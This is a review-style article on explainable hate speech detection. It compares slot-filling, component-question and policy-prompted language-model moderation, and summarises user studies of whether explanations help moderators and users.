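Suppose a site labels a flagged comment with the target "Muslims". The comment might have threatened Muslims, repeated a stereotype about them, or quoted an insult to reject it. Neither the label nor a highlight on the word "Muslims" shows which it did. A fuller explanation would name the people concerned, state what the comment said about them, and identify the rule against saying it.

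Researchers have built models that identify the target, the attack and the rule. Some compute the verdict from these three parts, while others produce the verdict first and generate the parts afterwards.

### Spelling out what a comment implies

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a form with seven fields for describing a post. Five have fixed answers: whether the post could offend anyone, whether the author meant to offend, whether it contains sexual references, whether it concerns a group, and whether the author seems to belong to that group. The other two are short texts that name the group and state what the post implies about it. For "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the group is women and the implied statement is that women are less qualified. The sentence contains no insult, so highlighting words in it could not convey the problem.

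Crowdworkers filled in the form for 44,671 posts, with three workers per post. They named exactly the same group 80% of the time. Their agreement on whether the post's author belonged to that group was only 0.17 on a scale that corrects for chance. Knowing whether the author belongs to the group helps to separate insults from friendly uses of the same words.

The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to fill in the form. It scored an F1 of 0.79 on offensiveness and named the targeted groups fairly well, but it often wrote a generic stereotype in place of what the post implied. One post complained about an election that Hamas had won. The workers wrote, among other things, that Muslims are authoritarian, while the model wrote that Muslims are terrorists. A site that sent such a statement to a commenter would accuse them of something they hadn't said. In a complaint about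 films with all-female casts, the model found no target.

GPT-2 predicts offensiveness before it generates the group and the implied statement, so in the basic version of the system the named target can't have caused the verdict. Sap and colleagues also tried a version that re-evaluates the fixed answers in light of the generated text, but this helped only slightly.

*Latent Hatred* (2021) applies the same idea to 6,346 tweets with indirect hate. It scores the generated statements by how many words they share with human-written statements, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

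### Computing the verdict from the parts

Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, reversed the order by having their model fill in the parts, which they call slots, before a fixed rule derives the verdict. They argue that nobody can learn a policy reliably from labelled examples alone. "Immigrants are parasites" breaks a typical hate speech policy, while "Artists are parasites" doesn't, because a profession is not a protected characteristic. A classifier trained only on labelled examples has to infer this distinction.

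Their dataset, PLEAD (Policy-aware Explainable Abuse Detection), contains 3,535 English posts. The policy behind it has four kinds of violation. Dehumanization, threats and derogation each require a target, a protected characteristic and the matching kind of attack. The fourth kind, support for hate crime, requires a hateful entity and an expression of support for it. A further slot, negative stance, records that the author rejects the hateful message. For derogation, the rule is

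violation = target AND protected characteristic AND derogatory opinion AND NOT negative stance.

Filled in correctly, the slots give these verdicts for "Gay people are idiots" and three variations:

| Comment | Target | Protected characteristic | Derogatory opinion | Negative stance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are idiots" | Gay people | Gay | are idiots | (empty) | derogation |
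| "Tall people are idiots" | Tall people | (empty) | are idiots | (empty) | no violation |
| "I am a gay person, ask me anything" | I | gay | (empty) | (empty) | no violation |
| "It's nonsense to say that gay people are idiots" | gay people | gay | are idiots | It's nonsense | no violation |

The toy classifier would flag every comment here except the second, because it responds to the word "gay".

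Anyone can check the last step of this calculation. If the software wrongly put "Tall" in the slot for protected characteristics, a moderator could delete it and the flag would disappear. But correcting an identity score in the model of Vaidya and colleagues has no effect. A platform could also use the filled slots to write a specific statement of reasons: "Your comment broke our rule on derogation because it calls people idiots for their sexual orientation."

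### Errors in the slots

The slots come from BART, a transformer that reads one text and writes another. It first writes a sketch of which slots the post fills, then reads the post again together with the sketch and adds the words. Over five training runs, the verdicts had an average F1 of 0.75. When the kind of violation also had to be correct, F1 was 0.57.

The model filled every slot correctly for only 14% of posts. This is a strict standard, since annotators matched one another on only 22% of the harmless posts and sometimes chose different but equally valid words. But a good verdict score is no evidence that the slots are correct, because a simpler model based on BERT had a slightly higher F1 for the verdict, 0.77, and didn't fill every slot correctly for any post.

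Calabrese and colleagues read a sample of the model's mistakes, which affect a notice in different ways:

| Slot | Typical error | Likely effect on a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model attaches the attack to the wrong group, or writes "women" where the post says "couples" | It names people the comment didn't attack |
| Protected characteristic | The model overlooks it in harmless posts | None, because these posts aren't flagged |
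| Kind of attack | The model confuses a derogatory opinion with a dehumanizing comparison | It cites the wrong rule for a correct flag |
| Negative stance | The model takes criticism of a hateful speaker for a derogatory opinion | It accuses someone who was objecting to hate |

The researchers attribute the invented targets to stereotypes that are common in the dataset. People can see how the rule turns the slots into a verdict, but a neural network still fills in the slots from the comment, and bias can enter at that step.

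The more transparent slot model also wasn't more accurate. RoBERTa, trained on the same posts to give only a verdict, had an average F1 of 0.80. On a test with deliberately misleading wording, RoBERTa scored 49 on average and the slot model scored 46.

F1 alone is a poor guide to a model's bias. Two RoBERTa models that differed only in their random starting point had the same F1, 0.81, but one was right on 63% of the positive sentences about groups in the HateCheck test suite and the other on 23%. The researchers don't report this test for the slot model, so it is unclear whether slots reduce wrongful flags on such sentences.

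### Asking separate questions

PLEAD needed thousands of posts with hand-marked slots. It takes less work to ask an existing model one question about each part and compute the verdict from the answers. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested this with structured decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of permitted answers and return one of those answers. The title refers to Jev, a hosted service from TypeSafe. All three researchers work at the University of Cyprus. Their paper mentions no connection with TypeSafe, but it has no statement about funding or conflicts of interest.

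In the direct condition, each model decided whether a text was hate speech. In the other condition, it answered component questions, such as whether the text targets people because of a protected characteristic and whether it conveys abuse. A fixed rule then combined the answers. For "Artists are parasites", the answers should be no and yes, so the text isn't hate speech.

The table shows results for five of the ten models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for the rest. In each cell, the first figure is for the direct question and the second for separate questions.

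| Model | Dynamic | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | HateCheck | Cost per 1,000 HateCheck texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.826 / 0.843 | 0.691 / 0.682 | 0.738 / 0.729 | 0.960 / 0.957 | $0.033 / $0.054 |
| Laya (open) | 0.655 / 0.534 | 0.695 / 0.732 | 0.733 / 0.775 | 0.701 / 0.690 | run locally |
| CoPE (open) | 0.826 / 0.824 | 0.676 / 0.667 | 0.641 / 0.637 | 0.936 / 0.940 | run locally |
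| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 / 0.851 | 0.691 / 0.627 | 0.677 / 0.622 | 0.974 / 0.950 | $0.120 / $0.129 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 / 0.895 | 0.682 / 0.683 | 0.776 / 0.720 | 0.976 / 0.978 | $1.177 / $1.256 |

Across all ten models, separate questions significantly improved 6 of the 30 results on the first three datasets and worsened 11. On HateCheck, they improved none of the 10 results and worsened 3.

Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a model flags a text only when it outputs yes to two questions, and its errors on the two are independent. If it correctly outputs yes to each question for 90% of hateful texts, it flags 81% of them. If it wrongly outputs yes to each question for 20% of harmless texts, it flags 4% of them. Separate questions therefore tend to reduce false positives and increase missed attacks. Laya's recall on Dynamic fell from 55% to 28%, mostly because it labeled hateful texts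 as not intentional.

A site can get a similar shift by moving the threshold. The researchers tuned a threshold on 200 labelled texts for three of the models and compared the direct question with separate ones on three datasets. Separate questions did significantly better in one of the nine comparisons and significantly worse in three. The reason to use separate questions is therefore the record they leave. One small model had flagged nearly every comment in the Measuring Hate Speech data, and separate questions corrected 1,255 of its false positives. In 96% of those cases, the model still found abuse but no attack on people's identity, so a reviewer knows where to look.

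The models were much better at identifying the group than the attack. All six structured decision configurations had a macro-F1 above 0.92 when choosing among seven groups on HateCheck, but none exceeded 0.54 when choosing among six types of conduct on Dynamic, such as derogation, dehumanization and threats. The tasks aren't equally hard, since most HateCheck sentences name their target and some types of conduct are rare. Still, the models were least reliable at identifying the type of attack, which a target label leaves out. The study doesn't include verdict accuracy for each target group.

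If comments were as short as HateCheck's sentences, direct questions at Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day would cost about $16,500 a day with Jev and $590,000 with GPT-6 Sol. Separate questions would raise Jev's daily cost to about $27,000. Paschalides and colleagues conclude that the component answers can support a review but shouldn't serve as verified reasons for a sanction, because no one has labelled the correct answers to the component questions.

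### Giving a model the whole policy

Policies differ in whom they protect. The definition behind Dynamic excludes attacks on people for being heterosexual, while HateCheck's covers sexual orientation in general. "Straight people are idiots" therefore breaks HateCheck's policy but not Dynamic's. A language model that reads the policy with each comment could in principle switch between policies without retraining.

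In practice, giving a model the definition often doesn't help. In the same study, supplying a dataset's own definition significantly improved agreement with its labels in 8 of 28 comparisons and reduced it in 8. It changed up to 28% of a model's decisions. CoPE, a 2025 classifier trained to apply any written policy, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets. A model can follow a definition correctly and still disagree with labels that people applied inconsistently. CoPE also outputs only 1 or 0, which shows that a model can apply a policy without giving a reason.

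In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested longer policies on posts from the social network Bluesky. They labelled 4,000 posts themselves, many with images, and gave models up to 3,000 words of policy. The rules that Bluesky's human moderators follow aren't public, so the researchers used the rules of Hive, the company behind the platform's automated labels. They compared giving models the written policy with giving them examples: ten past decisions for each label plus ten safe posts.

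The table covers 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Its last column gives the share of posts flagged in a separate set from verified organizations, such as news media and universities. None of the posts in that set broke the rules.

| System | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 | Organizations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | (in use) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 | policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0% |
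| Gemini 3.5 | examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 (open) | policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 (open) | examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout (open) | policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (open) | its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 (open) | policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
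| Mistral (open) | policy | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.6% |
| Shieldstral (open) | policy | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 7.3% |

Detailed rules helped mainly by making the models flag fewer posts. Given only label names and short descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than people did, and the detailed rules roughly halved the number they flagged. For the best model, examples worked about as well as rules but cost nearly three times as much. Examples also made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower.

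Llama Guard 4 (2025) and Shieldstral (2026) are safety classifiers, trained to detect unsafe requests to chatbots and unsafe replies. Each did worse than the general model it was built from. Shieldstral's developers trained it to accept different policies, yet it flagged a third of the random posts. A publisher looking to replace Perspective would therefore do better to test a general model as well.

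These results are limited evidence about hate speech in particular, because six of Bluesky's nine main labels concern sexual content, graphic images or self-harm. Fewer than 30 of the random posts broke any rule, so a single post changes recall by about four percentage points. The researchers left bias between target groups for future work. Cost is also a barrier. Labelling the 4,000 posts using the most detailed instructions cost $49 with Gemini 3.5 and $63 with GPT-5.6, or about $12 and $16 per 1,000 posts. That is at least ten times GPT-6 Sol's price for short texts without images.

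### Explanations from a dictionary

The models in the Bluesky study had to judge from general knowledge whether a word was a slur. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) supplies that knowledge separately, in lists of derogatory terms built from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary. The lists have 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries. Each entry describes the term's harmless and offensive meanings and the characteristic it targets.

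The system checks a text in two ways. In the first, it searches for listed terms, and a language model judges whether the text uses them offensively. One Greek word, for example, can mean "sister", "nun" or a slur for a gay man. In the second, the model judges whether the text attacks people for their identity, with or without a slur. If either check finds hate speech, the system flags the text and returns an explanation. If both do, the model merges the two explanations.

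Eighteen volunteers from organizations that work on online safety and digital rights labelled 1,600 tweets. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from February 2025, the combined system did better than the second check alone in every language. With smaller open models based on Llama, it did better in French and Greek but not in English.

| Language | F1, Claude: second check only | F1, Claude: both checks | F1, open model: second check only | F1, open model: both checks | Rating of explanations, Claude (1 to 5) |
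|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 4.24 |
| French | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 4.45 |
| Greek | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 3.35 |

Half of the English tweets were hateful. On a site where only 8% of comments were hateful, the same error rates would reduce Claude's precision in English from 92% to about 50%.

The ratings measure plausibility, or how well an explanation reflects why the text is hate speech. The system's instructions also separate the explanation from the decision. In the first check, the model reasons about the term's meaning before deciding, but its explanation has to borrow the dictionary entry's wording and leave out the earlier steps, so a commenter never sees that reasoning. In the second, the model outputs its decision before the explanation.

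One reliable part of such an explanation is the term it names. The first check can flag a text only if it contains a listed term, so the named term was necessary for that check's result. The text may still be flagged without the term if the second check also found hate speech.

The two checks also apply different rules. The researchers count a slur as derogatory even when someone uses it to tease a friend who doesn't belong to the group it targets. The instructions for the second check exclude slurs that aren't directed at people for their identity. If one explanation covered both checks, readers might not be able to tell which rule the comment broke.

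Liartis and colleagues warn that Wiktionary can lag behind changes in usage, so entries may still label a word offensive after trans people have reclaimed it. They corrected some entries and told the model to watch for reclaimed words. They don't report accuracy by target group, so it is unclear how often the system still flags trans people for using such words about themselves.

### Checking a model's stated reasons

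A language model can write a reason for any verdict, including a wrong one. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' later answers are consistent with the reasons they gave. The researchers asked three Llama models and one Ministral model whether texts from five datasets were toxic, and why. They then showed each model its own reasons and asked whether more were needed. For texts the model had called toxic, they also asked whether each reason was sufficient alone. For texts it had called non-toxic, they left out one reason at a time and asked whether the rest were enough.

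The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, reaffirmed its full list of reasons for more than 90% of texts. A smaller Llama model rated its reasons as sufficient for about half of the texts, but added more at least 80% of the time. The smallest Llama model and Ministral often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

The largest model scored between 0.06 and 0.14 out of 1 on whether a single reason was enough. The researchers count this as a failure because, in their view, one toxic element makes a text toxic. But that standard doesn't suit hate speech, which often depends on a combination of reasons. Under PLEAD's rule, neither "it insults people" nor "it is about gay people" is enough alone, so a model that rates each as insufficient is correct.

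Consistent explanations can also be unfaithful, because a model can give the same false reason every time. *HateXScore* (2026) comes closer to testing faithfulness with a measure of whether the words an explanation quotes are causally grounded. Other measures in the paper assess whether the explanation names a group that the policy protects and whether its parts fit together logically. On six datasets, the measures revealed failures that accuracy and F1 had missed.

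A model can also explain its decision by citing a rule instead of words in the comment. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to support their decisions on Bluesky posts with excerpts from the policy. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, cited similar rules when they agreed on a label and different ones when they disagreed. For example, one crude post told Christians that Christ could lick its author. Gemma 4 labelled it intolerant because it targeted Christians, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it rude because of its language. When two of the researchers judged which model had better policy support in such disagreements, their agreement score was only 0.25.

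The citations fit the decisions, but a model could choose a label first and then find a rule to match. Deleting the cited rule from the policy and running the model again would test for this, but the study doesn't report such an intervention. In PLEAD, the verdict is computed from the rules, so the effect of deleting one is known in advance.

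## What moderators and users understand from an explanation

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested whether seeing why a classifier flagged a comment helps people notice when the flag is wrong. The 480 participants, all American crowdworkers, each read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. For each comment, they guessed whether less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more than three quarters of people would find it toxic. The correct answers came from ratings by another 108 workers, and participants earned five cents for each correct guess.

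The researchers picked many comments that their classifier got wrong, so that there would be mistakes to catch. The classifier chose the right range for only 37.5% of the comments, and the researchers warned participants in the instructions that it was "not entirely reliable". Some participants saw its prediction, some saw red highlights on the words it treated as toxic, and others saw both or neither.

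| Shown with the comment | Correct | Too low | Too high | Same answer as the classifier | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 10.0 |

(The paper calls the "too low" and "too high" columns false negative and false positive rates. But they add up to 100% with the correct answers, so they appear to be shares of all answers.)

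Highlights didn't make people more accurate, whether or not they also saw the prediction. Participants who saw the prediction shifted their judgments towards it even when it was wrong, and highlights didn't prevent this. The only clear benefit of highlights was that they saved the time, about two seconds, that people otherwise spent weighing the prediction against their own opinion.

Highlights also changed which mistakes people made. The classifier highlighted little or nothing in comments it considered harmless, and participants were less likely to question missing highlights than visible ones. With highlights alone, they underestimated a comment's toxicity 35.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% for people without help. On a real site, moderators who responded to highlights the same way would probably remove fewer harmless comments and miss more attacks.

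One group saw the classifier's prediction with highlights from a different model, a simple list of toxic words. These highlights didn't reflect how the classifier made its prediction, yet people did about as well with them (51.8% correct) as with the real ones. The comparison is weak because around half of the comments had few or no highlights in any version. The study was also designed to detect differences of about five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

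### Tags for professional moderators

Crowdworkers don't know a platform's rules as well as its moderators do. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts from the PLEAD dataset: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the words that fill PLEAD's slots, such as the target and the kind of attack.

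The tags made moderators 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post. Over 1,000 posts, that is about 22 minutes out of five hours. The general rule text had no effect on speed. Neither type of explanation significantly changed accuracy.

Moderators varied widely around the average. Nine of the 25 became significantly faster with tags, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower. All three who slowed down had seen the tagged posts first, when they were still getting used to the material, so the order of the tasks probably explains part of the variation.

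In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. Most said they read the rule text only when in doubt, and 12% ignored it completely. This is unsurprising for people who already know the rules, but it matters for platforms that hope to help moderators by showing a rule next to each flag.

The tags came from human annotators rather than a classifier, because the best available model made too many errors. To imitate a fallible system, the researchers presented some harmless posts as violations (10% of the total) and gave the wrong explanation for some real violations (another 10%). The moderators' accuracy didn't change significantly even on these posts. This is reassuring about experienced moderators, but current models would give them wrong tags far more often.

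### Marking the group or the intent

PLEAD's tags identify the target and the attack together. In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately. They used GPT-4o to mark examples of groups and hostile intents, such as threats and derogation, and trained smaller models to add the same tags to other texts. They then asked 100 crowdworkers to decide whether posts were hate speech. Each judged about 63 posts, and at least four of five senior moderators had agreed on every one.

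| Shown with the post | People's accuracy | Seconds per post | Usefulness of highlights (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Groups highlighted | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random words in place of groups | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Intents highlighted | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random words in place of intents | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 | – |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 | – |

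Highlighting the group raised accuracy by one point over showing nothing, while highlighting the intent raised it by 12. Participants nevertheless rated the group highlights as fairly useful, so their opinion of an explanation was a poor guide to whether it helped them. Both kinds of highlight also slowed people down, unlike the tags in the Snapchat study. (The text of the paper gives 30 seconds for group highlights, but that is still slower than no highlights.)

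The gain from intent tags doesn't necessarily mean that participants understood the posts better. The tag "derogation" is nearly equivalent to the label "hate speech", so a participant could do well by giving that answer whenever the tag appeared. To find out whether people were judging for themselves, the researchers would need to compare participants' accuracy on correctly and incorrectly tagged posts, which the main results don't separate.

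The group result is also hard to interpret precisely. The classifier labeled 64% of the posts correctly in that condition and 70% in all the others, so the posts may have been harder, or the group tags may have misled the classifier.

A separate experiment supports the second possibility. Carvallo and colleagues inserted the tags into the text before giving it to HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, so the tags could influence its score. Compared with plain text, group tags lowered F1 in six of nine combinations of training and test data, in one case from 72.9 to 61.1. Intent tags raised F1 in all nine and always worked better alone than with group tags. In these tests, group tags also helped people only slightly, at best.

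### Naming only the target in hard cases

*BiasX* (2023) describes a more direct test of a target label. Its 454 crowdworkers acted as moderators for 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten that were subtly toxic, and ten that looked toxic but weren't. The researchers chose the hard posts from those a classifier had got wrong, keeping only the ones whose correct label they could agree on.

One group of participants saw no explanation. A second was told only which group a post targeted, as identified by a language model. The other two saw a sentence that also spelled out the stereotype the post implied or, if the post was harmless, explained why. Experts wrote these sentences for one group, and GPT-3.5 wrote them for the other.

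The target label alone, one or two words naming a group, didn't improve accuracy. It added about four seconds per post, roughly as much as a full-sentence explanation. Of the people who saw only the label, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. People shown only the label apparently spent the extra time working out what the named group had to do with the post.

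This result is striking because participants should have been able to infer the model's classification from the label. The researchers defined harmless posts as having no target, so any named group meant that the model had classified the post as toxic. Perhaps participants didn't realise this, or didn't trust the model.

Explanations written by experts raised people's accuracy by 7.2 points on subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on deceptively harmless ones. The benefit of GPT-3.5's explanations is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 2.4 points on subtly toxic posts, but its table shows 56.4% accuracy with GPT-3.5's explanations and 64.1% with the experts'. Subtracting the experts' 7.2-point gain from 64.1% leaves 56.9% for people without an explanation, which implies that GPT-3.5's explanations didn't help on these posts.

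GPT-3.5's explanations were correct for only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. It described one toxic post as harmless, and 39.8% of participants who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. For another post, it correctly identified a stereotype about transgender people, and participants' accuracy rose by 20.5 points. An average over both kinds of case gives a moderator little guidance on what to do with the next explanation.

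### Pointing out what people overlook

An explanation may help more if it adds something the moderator has missed. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to list features of a text that matter to the verdict but that an earlier judgment doesn't reflect. They tested it with 232 participants, who decided whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. The correct answer was the majority verdict of a large, varied group of raters. Participants always saw the verdict of one demographic group among those raters, and in some conditions they also received further help.

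Participants were right 60.9% of the time with the listed features and 49.8% of the time without them, which is no better than chance. With a direct prediction from another trained model, they were right 48.2% of the time, though they would have done better by following it. People also made poor use of a bare prediction in the study by Carton and colleagues. Unlike in that study, a short explanation helped here, perhaps because the researchers had trained the model specifically to supply missing information.

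The features describe what is in the conversation and how it bears on the verdict, but not why a classifier flagged it. A list of features could improve people's judgment and still be quite wrong about what influenced the classifier's score.

Other recent work with language models measures only how much people like the explanations. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a small study in which evaluators rated explanations of moderation decisions from five countries for fluency and helpfulness, and chose the model whose explanations they preferred. Most chose the open model Aya-23. The ToxCCIn study, in which annotators chose between two models' highlights, also measured appeal.

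### Persuasive explanations for the wrong verdict

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and also why it wasn't. They recruited 2,400 people to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), with three people for every combination of tweet and explanation. These are the average ratings with GPT-3's shorter explanations:

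| Tweets | No explanation | Argument that it is hateful | Argument that it isn't | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled non-hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Labelled hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

Arguments for the wrong verdict moved people's ratings away from the correct answer for both hateful and non-hateful tweets. For non-hateful tweets, people found the wrong arguments slightly more persuasive than the right ones (3.37 vs. 3.03 out of 5). A site that asks GPT-3 to justify every flag would therefore get persuasive arguments for many of its false positives.

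The paper also reports that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but this figure is less reliable. It compares the majority view of three people who saw an explanation with that of three others who didn't, and counts the tweets on which the two panels differed. The original labellers had disagreed on half the tweets in the study. If 60% of people consider a tweet hateful, two independent panels of three will reach different majorities 46% of the time, even when neither sees an explanation. Some of the changes may also have been corrections rather than errors. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence of persuasion, because they followed the direction of the argument.

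Seeing arguments for both sides barely changed the average ratings. Individual verdicts still changed, although longer, step-by-step arguments led to fewer changes. These longer arguments averaged 173 words per tweet, and 69 of 300 participants didn't scroll far enough to read them in full.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on people who report posts. Under the DSA, someone who reports illegal content has to explain why it is illegal. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, used a mock social network to report two illegal posts and choose the German law that each one broke. A third worked unaided, a third saw an AI assistant's suggestion of one law with a reason, and the rest saw an assistant's arguments for and against several laws. For each participant who had an assistant, it was right about one post and wrong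 about the other.

| Assistance | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Showing arguments for and against helped people avoid many of the assistant's mistakes, especially when it favoured a law close to the right one. Participants took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 when the assistant was right. In those cases, a single suggestion had a 4.7-point advantage in accuracy, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If the advantage is real and accuracy stays the same in practice, a single suggestion would produce more correct reports only when the assistant is wrong less than about 14% of the time.

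Participants also wrote their own reasons for each report. Two coders rated these reasons no better with either assistant than without one. People who picked the right law more often did not explain their choice any better, at least on a form that already prompted everyone for the relevant legal elements.

Wrong explanations don't always mislead. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that in fact-checking, explanations that pointed to specific parts of the evidence didn't make people rely more on wrong advice than giving no explanation did. The paper suggests that readers spot flaws more easily when they can compare an explanation with its source. A moderator can similarly check a quotation against the original comment, but can't check a claim about a classifier's score against anything on the screen.

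### After a removal

Users whose comments are removed have different needs than moderators do. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Of these users, 37% said they didn't understand why, and only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. This is one of the few studies to ask about understanding, but users who say they understand may still be wrong about the reason.

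Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, looked at behaviour instead, using 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for sites that can't write each one by hand.

Newer studies broadly agree. UF Warrington College of Business describes research on about 10,000 Reddit users, who broke fewer rules and wrote better posts after a removal. The improvement was larger when they learned the reason. *Who, Why, and How*, which covers 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, found that users complied more after moderation by bots than by humans. Explanations may also affect people who see them given to others. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), a study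 of two large Reddit communities, users who saw explanations of other people's removals later posted more than similar users who didn't.

None of these studies assigned explanations at random. Moderators may explain more often to people who seem willing to learn, and communities that explain removals may differ in other ways from those that don't. The studies try to adjust for such differences statistically, but can't rule out their effect.

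Even if explanations cause the improvement, users may not have understood how any software reached its decision. Someone who learns that a community bans links can stop posting them without knowing how a filter detects links. This works well when the removal was correct. But if a site wrongly removes "I am a gay person, ask me anything" and cites its rule on hate speech, the author might stop mentioning that they are gay. They would then have fewer comments removed, which would look like a success in a study of removals.

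### When moderators disagree

The explanations discussed so far each concerned a single verdict, but Reddit moderators sometimes reverse each other's verdicts. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 mostly political or controversial communities that publish their logs. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, had made opposite decisions about the same post or comment.

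Many disputes began when a bot removed something and a human restored it. The paper reports that 87% of disputed cases started with a bot and ended with a human, but also that bots took part in only 46% of disputed actions. These figures are hard to reconcile, but many disputes involved a bot by either count.

Explaining what triggered a flag can quickly settle whether it was a mistake. One community's bot removed a comment containing the phrase "too entrenched in education" and recorded the reason as "Transgender Topic ban; Matched: 'tren'". The reason is absurd, but it accurately describes what the filter did, so anyone who reads it can see that the filter matched part of the word "entrenched". If the bot had cited only the rule on transgender topics, a moderator would have had to search the comment for something that wasn't there.

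Human moderators, by contrast, disagreed with each other relatively often about trolling, harassment and hate speech, where a decision can depend on the commenter's intent. Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average been moderating for 51 days longer than that colleague. Differences in experience may therefore explain some of these disputes, though the log can't show whether the more experienced moderator was right.

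Suppose a gay user jokes to friends that "gay people are idiots", and one moderator removes the comment but another restores it. They disagree about whether the rule covers jokes about one's own group. Both already know which group the comment targets and which words are insulting, so they would learn nothing from a target label or a highlight. A notice to the user would have to state the interpretation behind the decision, such as "We remove insults to a group even when the author belongs to it." The user could then dispute that interpretation. But if the next moderator reads the rule differently, even an accurate explanation of this decision would not help the user predict the next one.

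Moderators seldom leave such explanations, and only 594,000 of the 3.7 million logged comments (16%) came with a reason the researchers could interpret. Language models don't solve this problem. The researchers gave six of them each community's description and rules and asked whether to remove or approve a comment. The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 on disputes between humans, where guessing would give 0.50. A model could still write a fluent reason for a final decision it can't predict.

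Disagreement also complicates the experiments above, because an answer counts as wrong if it differs from the chosen standard. In *BiasX*, more liberal participants matched the researchers' labels more often than conservative ones on all three types of post. Some of the conservative participants may have understood the posts but disagreed with the labels.

### The prediction test

The prediction test asks people what a classifier will do with a new or altered comment. The experiments in this section asked them other questions:

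| Study | What participants judged | What counted as correct | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | how many people would find a comment toxic | ratings by other crowdworkers | accuracy, speed, agreement with the classifier |
| Calabrese and colleagues | whether a post broke the policy | PLEAD's labels | speed, accuracy, preference |
| Carvallo and colleagues | whether a post was hate speech | labels checked by senior moderators | accuracy, speed, perceived usefulness |
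| *BiasX* | whether to allow, restrict or block a post | labels the researchers agreed on | accuracy, speed, mental effort |
| Wang and colleagues | how hateful a tweet was | no fixed answer; comparison with people who saw no explanation | persuasion, perceived quality |
| Guo and colleagues | whether a conversation was toxic | the majority of raters | accuracy |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | which law a post broke | the researchers' legal classification | accuracy, speed, quality of written reasons |

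None of these studies asked participants to predict a classifier's decision. Most of the explanations were about the text, and some studies had no classifier at all. A participant could therefore answer every question correctly without knowing what the software responds to.

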